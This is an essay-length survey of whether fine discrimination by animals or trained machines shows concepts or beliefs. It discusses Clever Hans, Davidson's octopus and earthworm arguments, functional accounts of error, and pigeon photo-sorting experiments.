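# Whether Fine Discrimination by Animals or Machines Shows That They Have Concepts or Beliefs

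## Discrimination, concepts and propositional attitudes

Animals and trained machines can often tell one kind of thing from another very accurately. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether this ability shows that the animals or machines have concepts or beliefs. Researchers still cite the early case of Clever Hans as a warning. In 1904 this Berlin horse seemed to count and do arithmetic, but he was responding to tiny movements of the people who questioned him.

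Hans's owner, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, had spent four years teaching him with wooden pins, a counting frame and a chart of numbers. Hans answered by tapping his right forefoot. When asked to add two fifths and a half, he tapped 9 and then 10, for nine tenths. He also appeared to spell words, tell the time and know the calendar, and experienced educators put him at about the level of a child of 13 or 14. Outright fraud looked unlikely because von Osten charged no fee, strangers got correct answers while he was away, and a commission of thirteen men reported in September 1904 that it had found no tricks.

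The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran a long series of tests, mostly in October and November of that year. The decisive step, according to Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911), was to ask the horse questions to which nobody present knew the answer. When Pfungst showed Hans number cards that only the horse could see, 8% of the answers were right, compared with 98% when the questioner knew the number. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could have known the sum. Hans got 3 out of 31 right. When the two men repeated each problem knowing the total, he got 29 out of 31. Large blinders had much the same effect as the questioner's ignorance. Hans gave two correct answers in the 35 trials where he certainly could not see his questioner, and was right 89% of the time when he could.

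Hans needed to see something, and Pfungst found out what it was by watching von Osten. After setting a problem, the questioner bent forward a little to look at the horse's hoof, and Hans started tapping. At the expected number, the questioner relaxed, their head jerked very slightly upward, and Hans stopped. Pfungst estimated von Osten's jerk at a fifth of a millimetre at most, and neither von Osten nor the other questioners knew they were making it. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and kept still until 14, Hans tapped 14. Bending down to write a note was enough to start Hans tapping, even without a question.

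Hans sometimes began an extra tap and drew the hoof back before it touched the ground, as if he had noticed he was about to miscount. Pfungst attributed this to the questioner's head moving a fraction of a second late, when the hoof was already on its way down. Signs that a creature has noticed its own mistake are treated as strong evidence in arguments about animal thought, but Pfungst's explanation does not require Hans to have noticed one.

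Hans did have a real ability to distinguish upward movements from others. He stopped tapping when the questioner raised the head, an arm or the whole body, but not when the questioner moved the head sideways or put a hand into the pocket where the carrots were. He could do this even with people he hardly knew: about forty people got answers from him with more or less success, and a philosophy student named Chaym got several correct ones on his only visit. Pfungst's laboratory work helps to explain why. He took the part of the horse, tapping with his hand while 25 people each thought of a number, and all but two of them made the same kind of involuntary movement when he reached it. The onlookers were right that Hans was telling things apart, but wrong about which things he was distinguishing.

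Pfungst concluded that Hans had not supplied the proof of animal thought that many people hoped for. But he held that one horse could not settle the matter for all animals, and that nobody had yet proposed a suitable method for finding conceptual thought in them if it existed.

Researchers call it a "Clever Hans effect" when an animal answers by using a human's unintended cues. *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?* describes how they have built special apparatus to keep animal and experimenter apart. But Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complained that too many papers were still getting through peer review without proper controls for cueing. In a 2026 learning experiment, *Effect of horse sleep behavior on performance*, an experienced trainer watched the other experimenters' posture and gaze for such cues while the first six of sixteen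 horses were tested.

### Discrimination and transfer

Discrimination is responding in reliably different ways to different kinds of things. A dog discriminates between two sounds if it reliably comes running at the rattle of its biscuit tin but sleeps through the rattle of keys. Discrimination in this sense does not require a mind, so a smoke alarm can also do it.

Transfer is applying a learned discrimination to items never seen in training. A toddler who learned to say "dog" from the neighbours' spaniel shows transfer by saying it at the first sight of a poodle. Hans also showed transfer when he stopped for Chaym. According to *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, psychologists typically test an animal for a concept by training it on one set of items and seeing whether it can apply what it has learned to new ones. A poor result can mislead because pigeons tend to avoid anything unfamiliar, so a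 drop in accuracy may reflect only the novelty of the items.

### Two uses of "concept"

Many psychologists use "concept" for whatever lets a creature treat varied items alike and extend that treatment to new ones. The classic statement is in Keller and Schoenfeld's *Principles of Psychology* (1950), a behaviourist textbook that explains psychology in terms of what organisms do and the conditions under which they do it. They held that, strictly speaking, nobody *has* a concept. A creature shows conceptual behaviour by acting in a certain way, and the essence of this behaviour is "generalization within classes and discrimination between classes". One of their examples is a child whose concept of a horse is still so broad that the child says "Horsie" on first seeing a cow or a camel. Another is a hunting dog that may chase a polecat or a hedgehog early in its training. Once the dog has learned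 to pursue only rabbits, they would say that its concept of rabbit excludes the other animals.

None of this requires speech, and Keller and Schoenfeld thought that human behavior shows this. They described a 1920 experiment in which the psychologist Clark Hull taught people to answer Chinese characters with nonsense words such as "li". The characters came in six lists of twelve, and those that shared a certain component also shared a word. People learned each new list faster than the one before. Yet some who made almost no errors on the last list could not pick out the components they were relying on.

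*Conceptualization in pigeons* (Wasserman, 2016) makes the definition precise enough to use in a laboratory. An animal that learns to make one response to a single photograph of a car and another to a single photograph of a chair is only discriminating between them. If it learns to do this with a dozen photographs of each, it may seem to have a concept, but it may simply have memorised all 24. It must therefore also respond correctly to photographs of cars and chairs it has never seen. It must be able to tell these new photographs from the old ones, because otherwise its success would amount to a failure to notice any difference.

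Donald Davidson (1917–2003), an American philosopher, used the word "concept" in a more demanding sense. For him, having the concept of a horse means being able to judge that something is a horse, where the judgement can be true or false for the one who makes it. Responding differently to horses and cows is not enough, however fine the distinctions are or however well they carry over to new animals. He distinguished merely reacting alike to the members of a class from responding to them *as* members of that class.

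Scientific papers can move from one use to the other without noting the change. *Perceptual category learning of photographic and painterly stimuli in rhesus macaques* opens by observing that people do not simply see a thing but see it as a type of thing, which is close to Davidson's use. A few lines later it shifts to Keller and Schoenfeld's use, crediting animals with the ability to categorise faces, plants, cars and paintings because they sort such pictures correctly, including pictures new to them.

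### Propositional attitudes

Judging that something is a horse is a propositional attitude, a state such as a belief, desire or doubt whose content can be stated in a that-clause. If Anna believes that the corner shop is shut, her brother doubts that it is, and the shopkeeper's rival hopes that it is, all three have attitudes to the same proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021) mentions, as part of the background to much animal research, a common theory of action on which such states cause behaviour. On this theory, Anna drives to the petrol station because she wants milk and believes that the corner shop is shut.

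A belief represents things as being a certain way, and the believer is mistaken if they are not that way. A mental picture by itself does not commit a person to thinking that what it shows is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* gives the example of someone who has just looked along a railway line. They can close their eyes and vividly picture the rails meeting in the distance without believing that they meet.

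### What is verbal in the dispute and what is not

The dispute over whether animals have concepts is partly about what the word "concept" means. A pigeon that has learned to peck at photographs of people, and does so even with photographs it has never seen, has a concept as Keller and Schoenfeld use the term. Davidson could accept the full record of pecks and still deny that the pigeon has a concept, which would not yet contradict Keller and Schoenfeld.

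The same thing happens with other mental terms in animal research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some scientists count an animal as showing empathy if it catches another's emotion, while some philosophical accounts of empathy require more. Stating a definition at the start helps readers, but the choice of definition still affects which animals researchers study and what they count as evidence.

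Agreeing on vocabulary does not settle the dispute. Everybody can agree that the hunting dog chased a polecat, and about how training later changed what it chased, but still disagree about whether the dog took the polecat to be a rabbit. If it did, it was mistaken by its own standard, because the polecat was not what the dog took it to be. If the polecat merely triggered the chase, the dog did something its trainer did not want but was not mistaken about anything. A smoke alarm set off by burnt toast is like the dog in this second case. The householder calls it a false alarm, but the alarm had no belief about whether there was a fire. Similarly, when Hans tapped 20 times in answer to a request for 13, he made an error only by the standard of someone who wanted 13.

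No choice of words will settle whether a creature takes things to be a certain way, or whether it can be mistaken by its own standards as well as by those of the people watching. Most of the disagreement about particular animals is about what kind of behaviour, if any, would show this.

### Three positions

Davidson held that an animal without language has no thoughts at all. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that a creature cannot have beliefs without the concept of belief, that it cannot have that concept without language, and that every other kind of thought depends on belief. René Descartes had reached a similar conclusion in the seventeenth century, but his reason was that speech is the only certain sign of thought.

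Other philosophers hold that thought comes in simpler and richer forms, and that animals can have the simpler ones. Norman Malcolm, replying to Descartes, distinguished thinking that something is so from entertaining the thought, or bringing it before one's mind. According to Malcolm, a dog barking up at a tree may think that the cat is in the tree, even though it cannot entertain that thought. Philosophers who take this approach disagree about what the simpler kind of thinking involves and which animals are capable of it.

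The third position holds that sorting which transfers to new items is already conceptual. Wasserman defends it, arguing that Keller and Schoenfeld's proposal is correct and that animals without language are quite capable of conceptualisation. Keller and Schoenfeld treat "concept" as a name for a kind of behaviour, so on their view, to sort new items properly is to have the concept. The position is less definite about belief, which their definition of conceptual behaviour does not mention.

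### Trained machines

Keller and Schoenfeld's definition is not restricted to living things. An image classifier is a program that learns to label pictures. Its makers give it photographs that people have already labelled, and a training procedure adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until the program's outputs match the labels. They then test it on photographs held back from training. Psychologists do roughly the same with pigeons when they train them to make a discrimination and then test whether it transfers.

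*Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts*, a 2021 paper on networks trained to recognise relations in pictures, also reviews experiments on animals. It cites pigeons that learned to sort pictures into "person" and "nonperson", along with similar results in monkeys, gorillas and orangutans, and presents these findings as a sign that not only humans can learn to form abstractions.

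If having a concept only requires sorting new items correctly, a classifier can have one. If it also requires judgement, correct sorting leaves open whether the program judges that a picture shows a horse or only produces the label "horse" when given horse pictures. Hans's case adds the practical worry that a program may reach the right labels by using a cue its makers never thought of.

Language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive, readily produce sentences such as "I believe that this is a horse". A philosopher who holds that thought requires language can deny that pigeons think because they have no language. For a language model, the same philosopher must first decide whether producing such sentences amounts to having a language, and then whether belief requires anything more.

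## The octopus trained to tell V from W, and Davidson's argument

In a 2001 essay, Davidson used an octopus as his example of discrimination without concepts. He pointed out that an octopus can learn to react one way to a V and another way to a W, but he denied that this gives it even a vague and poor concept of either letter. Biologists at the Zoological Station in Naples had carried out almost exactly this training about forty years earlier.

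### Training an octopus

*Simultaneous Shape Discrimination in Octopus After Removal of the Vertical Lobe* (Muntz, Sutherland and Young, 1962) described eight common octopuses that learned to choose between a white V and a white W lying on its side. Each octopus had its home at one end of a metre-long tank. The experimenters placed both shapes, cut from Perspex and fixed to transparent rods, at the far end with a partition between them. After five seconds they raised a transparent door. The octopus got a small piece of sardine if it swam out and attacked the right shape, and an 8-volt shock if it attacked the wrong one. The shapes changed sides at random, so an octopus could not do well by always going to the same side. If it stayed at home for 30 seconds, the experimenters lured it out with a piece of sardine and then pulled the sardine away, after which it usually attacked one of the shapes.

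By the end of training, the octopuses chose correctly 75–80% of the time. They found this problem moderately hard and did better on easier pairs. Octopuses trained to tell a square from a slanted parallelogram averaged 93% after about a month. Four others, rewarded with food for choosing a black square over a white one, reached about 92%, even though octopuses strongly prefer white squares.

The experimenters were studying the brain, so after the training they removed the vertical lobe, a part that affects learning, from four of the eight octopuses. Three of these four still showed signs of telling the V from the W. The experimenters inferred that octopuses store the difference between the shapes mostly elsewhere, probably in the optic lobes. In *A Theory That Missed the Mark*, Sutherland recalled choosing octopuses because their visual system evolved from very different structures than that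 of vertebrates. Comparing how octopuses and vertebrates classify shapes might therefore help explain how each visual system works.

An octopus that can see the person presenting the shapes might be responding to the person, as Hans did. Boal (1996), in *A Review of Simultaneous Visual Discrimination as a Method of Training Octopuses*, found no octopus experiment that fully ruled this out. When Boal stood behind barriers and tried to teach four octopuses to choose between two kinds of shell, none showed any sign of learning. The published V and W figures also gave only the final accuracy, so they did not show that the animals had improved. Boal still thought it more reasonable to conclude that octopuses can learn such discriminations than to attribute all the successes to unnoticed cues.

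Later work supports that judgement. Bublitz, Weinhold and colleagues (2017), in *Reconsideration of Serial Visual Reversal Learning in Octopus*, showed the shapes on a monitor, hid behind a curtain, watched through a camera and gave no shocks. All four octopuses learned to choose the rewarded shape at least 80% of the time. The fastest, which had to tell a bird-like shape from a house-like one, took 60 trials, and the slowest took 459. The experimenters then swapped the rewarded and unrewarded shapes, and did so again each time an octopus learned the new arrangement. One octopus made 305 errors before it mastered the first swap and only 28 before it mastered the fourth. Two others never mastered the first swap, one of them despite 1,463 trials.

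### From reacting to judging

Davidson accepted results of this kind but thought that much more impressive things could happen without thought. A fly has two small organs behind its wings, called halteres, which beat as it flies and work like gyroscopes. Its eyes seem to connect directly to the halteres, which control the wing muscles, and this is how the fly escapes the swatter. The system also separates the aerodynamic forces on the wings from the forces produced by the fly's own turning. It works far too fast for the fly to be thinking about it.

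He also imagined someone designing a robot to survive among enemies and in bad weather. The designer would give it sensors, defensive strategies, ways of collecting energy and the ability to learn, so it would distinguish many things. If it attacked a harmless rock, for example, this would be a mistake only from the designer's point of view, because the purpose was the designer's. Nothing in the design would give the robot the idea that things may be different from how they seem.

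Davidson granted that horses and other animals recognise individual people, find their way back to places and learn all sorts of tricks. But he held that an animal can learn how to act without learning that anything is the case. A horse that has learned to turn in at a certain gate has acquired a habit, but Davidson denied that it has also learned that its stable is behind the gate.

Davidson denied that a horse has even a simple concept of the gate just because it can tell the gate from other things. If telling things apart were enough, he argued, an earthworm would have the concepts of dry and moist, and a sunflower would have the concepts of day and night. He assumed that nobody would want to say this. He also argued that an earthworm that eats poison has not mistaken it for food, because the poison was a stimulus that made it eat.

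He therefore kept the word "concept" for cases where a creature can be mistaken from its own point of view. An octopus that attacks Vs is disposed to act in a certain way whenever a V appears. To respond to a shape *as* a V, it would have to judge, rightly or wrongly, that the shape is a V. Davidson held that a creature that can have a concept, entertain a proposition, form a judgement or grasp the idea of truth can do all four.

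### How much the earthworm proves

The earthworm argument is that discrimination cannot be sufficient for having a concept, because earthworms discriminate but have no concepts. This works against anyone who defines concepts by discrimination alone, but many psychologists require more. Wasserman, for instance, requires an animal to respond correctly to new photographs that it can tell from the old ones, and a sunflower that follows the sun does nothing like this. The sunflower example therefore shows that some discrimination falls short of thought, but not that the octopus's does.

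Many animals' abilities fall between a sunflower's and a person's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes honeybees that learned to choose the corridor with the same colour as the room they had entered by. When the researchers used smells instead of colours, these bees chose the corridor that smelled like the entry room. Bees trained to choose the different colour chose the different smell. Although a bee is an insect like Davidson's fly, one that can do this has learned something more general than to approach blue.

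Davidson did consider learning, and said that an animal that learns to avoid certain foods does not, for that reason alone, have the concept of the inedible. He may be right, but the earthworm example doesn't show it. That example depends on nearly everyone agreeing that earthworms have no concepts, and people do not agree about animals that learn and generalise. For those animals, Davidson needs his separate claim that a creature with concepts must be able to be mistaken from its own point of view.

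Those who treat a concept as a kind of behaviour, as Keller and Schoenfeld do, could accept the result that Davidson found absurd. They would lose little by granting an earthworm a very crude concept of moisture. Davidson called this a terminological mistake because it obscures the difference between reacting and judging. But people who use "concept" for the earthworm can still mark that difference with another word, so his objection is mainly a reason to be careful with the vocabulary.

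Davidson's comparison between a horse and an untaught stargazer has a similar limit. He wrote that someone could easily teach him to pick out planets as lights that are smaller than the sun and moon and do not twinkle, without his having a clear idea of what a planet is. A person taught this way would lack the concept of a planet but would still have the concept of a light that does not twinkle. The example therefore shows that a horse may pick out men without having our concept of a man, but it leaves open whether the horse has any concepts at all, which Davidson himself said was the important question. He also allowed that thought comes in degrees and that it is hardly worth trying to fix exactly where it starts, which makes it harder to defend a flat denial that any animal thinks.

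### Concepts that depend on other concepts

Davidson's next reason is holism, the view that a concept is partly defined by its links to many others. He argued that to wonder whether you are seeing a black snake, you must have some idea of what a snake is. You must have beliefs such as that snakes are animals, have no feet and are smaller than mountains, and that whatever is black is not green. There is no fixed list of such beliefs, but someone who had none of them could not be wondering about a snake.

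This is also why Davidson thought no creature could have just one belief. Suppose an animal seeks out sunny places and avoids the shade. It would be easy to build a machine that does the same, and we would not say that the machine has any thoughts. Before saying that the animal believes the sun is shining, Davidson wanted evidence that it understands what it is for the sun to shine. The animal would have to show that it could mistakenly believe that the sun is shining, and he thought it could show this only if it had many other beliefs.

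The octopus seems to do badly by this standard. Its training links the V to an attack and a piece of sardine, and the W to a shock. But the experiment was not designed to look for any other links the octopus may have made. The octopus could only attack one of two shapes or stay at home, so it had little opportunity to show them.

Davidson set a demanding standard for how many links are enough. He held that thought requires the equivalent of "all" and "some", together with something like pronouns, which let us keep talking about the same thing. He argued for this from the study of language. If a language had only a limited stock of names and predicates, plus "and", "or" and "not", its speakers could still produce endlessly many sentences. But we could explain what makes each basic sentence true by taking it as a whole, without supposing that its parts stand for things. We have to treat speakers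 as talking about objects only when they can say that *something* is both red and round. Davidson concluded that we have good reason to think no other animal meets such conditions, and that certainly no machine does, although he did not doubt that someone could in principle build a machine that thinks.

That argument is about what we must assume to interpret a language. It applies less directly to an animal without language, unless we already accept that an animal's thoughts would have to be structured like sentences.

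Holism also seems to threaten communication between people. No two people share all their background beliefs about snakes, so if those beliefs fix the concept, perhaps no two people ever think about the same thing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore took this consequence to refute holism. Davidson answered that two people need only be similar enough to understand each other. He compared beliefs to a spider's web, where pulling one thread can shift many others, but a few adjustments elsewhere can leave most of them in place. This is a reasonable defence, but it weakens holism as an argument against animals having concepts. If concepts can be more or less alike, an animal that makes a few of the connections we do might have a concept a little like ours. We would still need to work out what such a concept would let us say about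 a dog's beliefs.

### Any response fits some rule

Davidson thought the real difference between the octopus and a creature with concepts was that the octopus lacks the idea of error. Suppose we have trained an octopus to choose the W and it chooses the V. It may miss a meal, but its choice is an error only by our classification. Drawing on the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, Davidson argued that whatever the octopus does fits some rule or other.

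In an invented example, a trainer shows an octopus two Vs and two Ws, one at a time, and rewards it for attacking the Vs. It learns to attack both Vs and leave both Ws alone. At least two rules fit everything it has done but imply different responses to a fifth shape it has never seen.

| Shape | Rule A: attack anything made of two strokes | Rule B: attack anything that opens upwards |
|---|---|---|
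| Large V | attack | attack |
| Small V | attack | attack |
| Large W on its side | leave alone | leave alone |
| Small W on its side | leave alone | leave alone |
| V on its side (new) | attack | leave alone |

If the octopus attacks the V on its side, a trainer who had Rule B in mind will record an error, while a trainer who had Rule A in mind will record a success, even though the octopus has done the same thing in both cases. Many other rules also fit the four training shapes. With ten new shapes, each of which the octopus could attack or leave alone under a given rule, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to sort the new shapes that are all consistent with the training.

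Real experiments contain the same ambiguity. Many octopus trainers begin by showing the rewarded shape alone. As Boal pointed out, an octopus that later picks this shape over another may only be telling a familiar, rewarded shape from an unfamiliar one. The reversals by Bublitz and colleagues are an even clearer case. Two of their octopuses first earned food by choosing a horizontal rectangle over a vertical one. When the experimenters switched the reward to the vertical rectangle, the same choice became an error, even if nothing about the octopus had changed.

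Researchers can test which rule the octopus is using, for example by showing it the V on its side, without reward, and seeing what it does. Such tests, which are how researchers study what animals have learned, can fill gaps in our knowledge of the octopus, but they do not solve Davidson's problem. Suppose the tests went on until we could predict every attack, including those made in bad light or just after a shock. The resulting rule would completely describe the octopus's dispositions, so the octopus could never break it, and nothing it did could count as a mistake.

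We find "attack the Vs" simpler than "attack the Vs, and also small Ws in bad light", but that doesn't show that the octopus is following the simpler rule and sometimes slipping. Davidson held that the creature itself must be able to recognise the error. In his view, any account that starts from the classes that seem natural to us and counts every departure as an error misses the point that matters.

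The argument applies to people too. When a child calls a bull a cow, she may be misapplying the concept of a cow or correctly applying a concept that covers both cows and bulls. Davidson agreed that nothing she does with that one sentence can settle which, but he thought her other sentences could help. If she also learns to say "That's an udder", we can check whether she says it of cows but usually not of bulls. So the fact that many rules fit a creature's behaviour does not by itself show that the creature is not applying a concept. Davidson also needs to claim that people have a way of picking out one rule as the right one, and that an octopus does not.

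### Functions that can fail

The American philosophers Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan tried to explain error without assuming that the creature already thinks about errors. They proposed that a state can have the function of indicating something and can fail to perform that function, just as a heart can fail to pump whether or not anyone notices.

Dretske was especially interested in functions that come from learning. Suppose some state in the octopus's brain tends to occur when a V is in front of the animal. At first the state has no special influence on what the octopus attacks. During training, the octopus is rewarded for attacking when the state is present, so the state comes to control attacking *because* it indicates a V. On Dretske's account, the state has then acquired the function of indicating Vs. If a badly lit W later causes the same state, the state misrepresents the W as a V.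 The octopus's own history of learning sets the standard for what counts as misrepresentation. Muntz and colleagues' conclusion about the optic lobes at least suggests where to look for such a state.

Millikan relied more on evolution, and in 1990 she took up Wittgenstein's problem about rules. Her example was the male hoverfly, which darts after passing females and sets its course by how fast the female's image moves across its eye. Endlessly many rules fit all the turns hoverflies have ever made, but only some help explain why the ancestors of today's males caught females and left offspring. Millikan argued that this history determines which rule the male's steering mechanism is supposed to follow, so a hoverfly that breaks that rule has turned the wrong way even if its turn fits some other rule.

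This is a serious answer to the claim that an animal's errors are errors only by our classification. It leaves some ambiguity, but a function can be somewhat vague and still make some responses mistakes. In the invented case above, everything that earned food was made of two strokes and also opened upwards, so we cannot tell from the octopus's history which of these features its brain state has the function of indicating. But a W on its side has neither feature, so attacking one would be a mistake whichever we choose.

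Davidson could hardly object that history is irrelevant to thought. In 1987 he argued that if lightning struck a swamp and accidentally produced an exact physical copy of him, the copy would have no thoughts because it lacked the right history. Going by what he said about the robot and the earthworm, he would probably answer that a malfunction is not a misjudgement. A faulty heart has not misjudged anything, and neither has a smoke alarm set off by burnt toast. If a state in the octopus's brain fails to do what learning or evolution shaped it to do, something in the octopus has malfunctioned, but Davidson required the octopus to be able to recognise that it was wrong.

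Dretske and Millikan can accept that an octopus does not recognise its mistakes in this way and still say that it represents things wrongly. The dispute is then whether error requires the ability to recognise error. If it does, functions are not enough for error, however precisely we can state them. Davidson supports the requirement with his view that a believer must understand that beliefs can be false, but that view needs its own argument. Without it, the octopus's mistakes could well be its own in the modest sense that they are failures by a standard its own learning had set.

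### Two observers and a lion

Davidson thought that a creature can check its reactions only against those of another creature. He asked the reader to imagine two individuals who can see each other. Whenever a lion appears, each hides behind a tree and sees the other hide. After a while, one who has not seen the lion will hide because the other does. Now suppose that both are looking at the same lion in poor light, and one of them reacts as they normally would to a gazelle, so their reactions to the same animal differ.

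He called this arrangement triangulation. The two observers and the lion form a triangle, and each observer reacts both to the lion and to the other observer. Davidson thought these conditions were necessary for either observer to have the idea of error, but not sufficient to explain how they come to have it.

Davidson also meant triangulation to settle what a thought is about. When someone sees a lion, the lion causes light to reach the eye, and the light causes nerves to fire. The philosopher Tyler Burge had proposed that a perceptual belief is about its normal cause. Davidson objected that the lion, the light and the firing nerves are all normal causes, so the proposal does not determine which of them the belief is about. Two observers receive different light and have different nerves, so the nearest cause they share is the lion.

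But one animal with two senses seems able to do something similar. Kawashima and Ikeda (2025), in *Cross-Modal Object Recognition and Reliability Between Visual and Tactile Senses in Octopus*, taught octopuses to choose between a ball and a cross. Octopuses that had learned about the object only by touch recognised it immediately by sight alone. Light on an eye and pressure on an arm are very different stimuli, and the nearest thing they have in common is the object. By Davidson's own reasoning, this should help to pick out the object as what the octopus is responding to, even without a second octopus.

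Experiments with mirrors offer similar evidence. Science News' *Crabs can’t hide from an octopus with a mirror* describes three octopuses that learned to find a crab from its reflection. In a test with a crab on a video screen behind them, they chose the correct side in about 73% of trials. In 59% of those correct trials, they climbed over the side walls of their chamber to reach the crab on the screen instead of heading for the mirror. The evidence is limited, since there were three animals, each doing only about one trial a day, but it suggests that an octopus can be guided by an object's position in its surroundings, even when the light from the object arrives from another direction.

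Davidson could reply that a second sense only adds more stimulation. He compared the senses to messengers and argued that if we doubt the first ones, sending for more does not help. But an observer also learns of a companion's reaction by seeing it, for example when the companion hides behind a tree, which also stimulates the observer's eyes. If touch cannot give the octopus a standard for checking sight, Davidson needs to explain why the sight of another creature can.

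The lion scene may also assume what it should explain. If the two observers are only reacting to the lion and to each other, then one has hidden and the other has reacted as if to a gazelle, and we call the second reaction a mistake because we know that the animal is a lion. If instead one observer *takes* the other to be wrong about the lion, that observer already has the idea of error. Saul Kripke, another American philosopher, had suggested that a learner makes a mistake by failing to apply a word as the teacher would. Davidson made almost the same objection to him, that this does not distinguish a learner who misapplies the teacher's concept from one who correctly applies a different concept. The same problem arises for the two observers in Davidson's own scene.

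Davidson's best defence is that he never promised to explain thought in terms of things that involve no thought. He said he did not see how any natural-scientific account of the stimuli reaching an isolated creature could explain concepts. If triangulation is only a necessary condition, it does not have to explain the idea of error completely. But then it does little to distinguish people from animals, since many animals react to things and to each other's reactions. Even octopuses, which mostly live alone, may do this. Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto reported in 1992 that octopuses could learn which of two coloured balls to attack by watching a trained octopus. Boal notes that critics questioned whether this was learning by observation or something simpler, such as the trained octopus drawing attention to the ball.

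On Davidson's account, people finally get the idea of error by learning to explain mistakes. They come to say or think that something only looked green, or that what they had taken for an oasis was a mirage. This lets them distinguish how things seemed from how they were. Davidson's examples are all things that a speaker would say, and he believed that thought depends on language. The example of two observers hiding from a lion does not establish that dependence, because neither observer needs to speak.

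## Pigeons that sort photographs

In 1964 the Harvard psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained five pigeons to peck at a key when a colour slide showed at least one person and to hold back when it showed nobody. This task was harder than that of the octopuses in Naples, which saw the same few shapes repeatedly, because the people looked very different from one slide to the next. The pigeons learned quickly and also responded correctly to slides they had never seen. *Mechanisms of object recognition* (Soto and Wasserman, 2014) reviews fifty years of such experiments, in which pigeons learned to sort photographs of cars, chairs and flowers, human faces by expression, and paintings by artist.

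### Trees, water and one woman

Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976), in *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*, extended the method to three new classes. Of their eleven pigeons, four had to pick out trees, three water, and four a particular woman in her late twenties, who let a photographer follow her from time to time for about a year. Each experiment used between 1,600 and 1,840 colour pictures, half of which showed the target. Cable took them in all four New England seasons and did not compose them around the target, so a tree might be small, off centre or half hidden. Water could be the Atlantic from the air or an obscure puddle. Many of the pictures without water showed something shiny, smooth or blue, and pictures of ice without liquid water counted as having no water.

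The birds saw 80 pictures a day, for about 30 seconds each. While a tree picture was on the screen, pecking a key next to it produced food at irregular intervals. Pecking at a treeless picture produced nothing, and the picture was not removed until the bird had gone ten seconds without pecking. A pigeon could tell from the food alone that a picture was a rewarded one, so the experimenters counted only pecks before the first food arrived. After about 75 days of training on a changing pool of pictures, they ran ten sessions using only new pictures, 800 in total per experiment.

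Some birds pecked much faster than others, so no fixed number of pecks could count as a correct answer. The experimenters instead ranked each day's pictures by how fast the bird had pecked at them. Their score is the chance that a tree picture picked at random drew faster pecking than a treeless picture picked at random. Here is an invented ranking of six pictures:

| Picture | Pecks per minute | Treeless pictures ranked below it |
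|---|---|---|
| Oak | 90 | 3 |
| Birch | 70 | 3 |
| Celery (no tree) | 55 | |
| Distant pine | 40 | 2 |
| Street (no tree) | 20 | |
| Beach (no tree) | 5 | |

Three tree pictures and three treeless ones make 3 × 3 = 9 pairs. The tree picture ranks higher in 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 of them, so the score is 8/9, or about .89. A bird that sorted perfectly would score 1, and a bird that pecked without regard to trees would score about .5.

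On the new pictures, the average score was .853 for trees, .790 for water and .790 for the woman. The birds did better than chance, by the usual statistical standard, in at least 103 of the 108 sessions with usable data. They did about as well with only new pictures as in sessions that mixed old and new ones. Cable may have taken clearer pictures of trees, so the higher score for trees does not show that they are easier for pigeons.

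The birds' responses to some individual pictures are more impressive than their averages. In the tree experiment, at least three of the four birds correctly rejected a picture of a stick of celery. In the experiment with the woman, at least three of the four correctly rejected pictures of her husband wearing her scarf and of another woman in her apartment, but at least three treated a picture of her child as a picture of her. The child sometimes appeared beside her in the rewarded pictures, so the birds may have learned to peck at the child as well.

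Herrnstein and colleagues worried, as Pfungst had with Hans, that the birds were following some cue they had not thought of, such as the sound of a switch. So they picked one set of new pictures that they found easy and another that they found hard. On the hard set, nine of the eleven birds dropped to roughly chance. Four birds did better than usual on the easy set, while two failed even the easy pictures after struggling with the hard ones the day before. One bird was about equally good at both, so a hidden cue remains possible for that bird. For the rest, the cue was evidently something in the pictures, and what made a tree hard for people to spot tended to make it hard for pigeons too.

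Experience outside the laboratory can't explain much of this. The birds lived on the seventh floor, with trees in view about 180 metres away. The only water they could see was in their drinking cups and perhaps an occasional mop pail. They had never met the woman.

### Memory, shared features or a rule

A pigeon could do some of this by remembering pictures. William Vaughan and Sharon Greene showed in 1984 that pigeons have an extraordinary memory for them. Memory alone doesn't explain how a pigeon sorts pictures it has never seen. On what psychologists call an exemplar account, the bird treats a new picture like the remembered ones it most resembles. On a common-elements account, it learns which visual features tend to go with food, whether or not it remembers any whole picture. On a rule account, it has grasped a general rule, such as "peck if there is a tree", and applies it.

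Herrnstein and colleagues rejected the traditional common-elements account because they could not find any elements common to all the pictures in a category. The birds pecked at pictures of trees that were not green, leafy, woody or branching, and some of these features are not unique to trees, since celery is also green and leafy. They suggested that pigeons respond to clusters of features, none of which is necessary or sufficient, and that something inborn limits the groupings a pigeon will try. They did not mean that the categories themselves are inborn, and called the idea of an inborn category for one young woman living in Cambridge around 1970 "manifest nonsense".

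Experimenters can test the role of memory by assigning photographs of, say, cars and flowers to two groups at random, so that a pigeon can sort them only by remembering each picture. Pigeons can learn such groupings, but *The pigeon as a model of complex visual processing and category learning* (Wasserman et al., 2024) reports that random grouping "severely slows" learning compared with sorting the same pictures into real categories. If the birds only memorised pictures one by one, the two tasks should be equally hard. Pigeons can also learn real categories when no picture appears twice, although repetition helps.

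In a 1988 experiment that Soto and Wasserman describe, pigeons chose among four keys, two for pictures from one category and two for pictures from another. To get every answer right, a pigeon had to remember which key went with each picture. A pigeon that guessed would be right 25% of the time. One that knew only which pair of keys went with each category would be right 50% of the time, and would err only by choosing the other key in the correct pair. The pigeons went through this stage, sorting by category before they learned the individual pictures, even though sorting by category lost them food.

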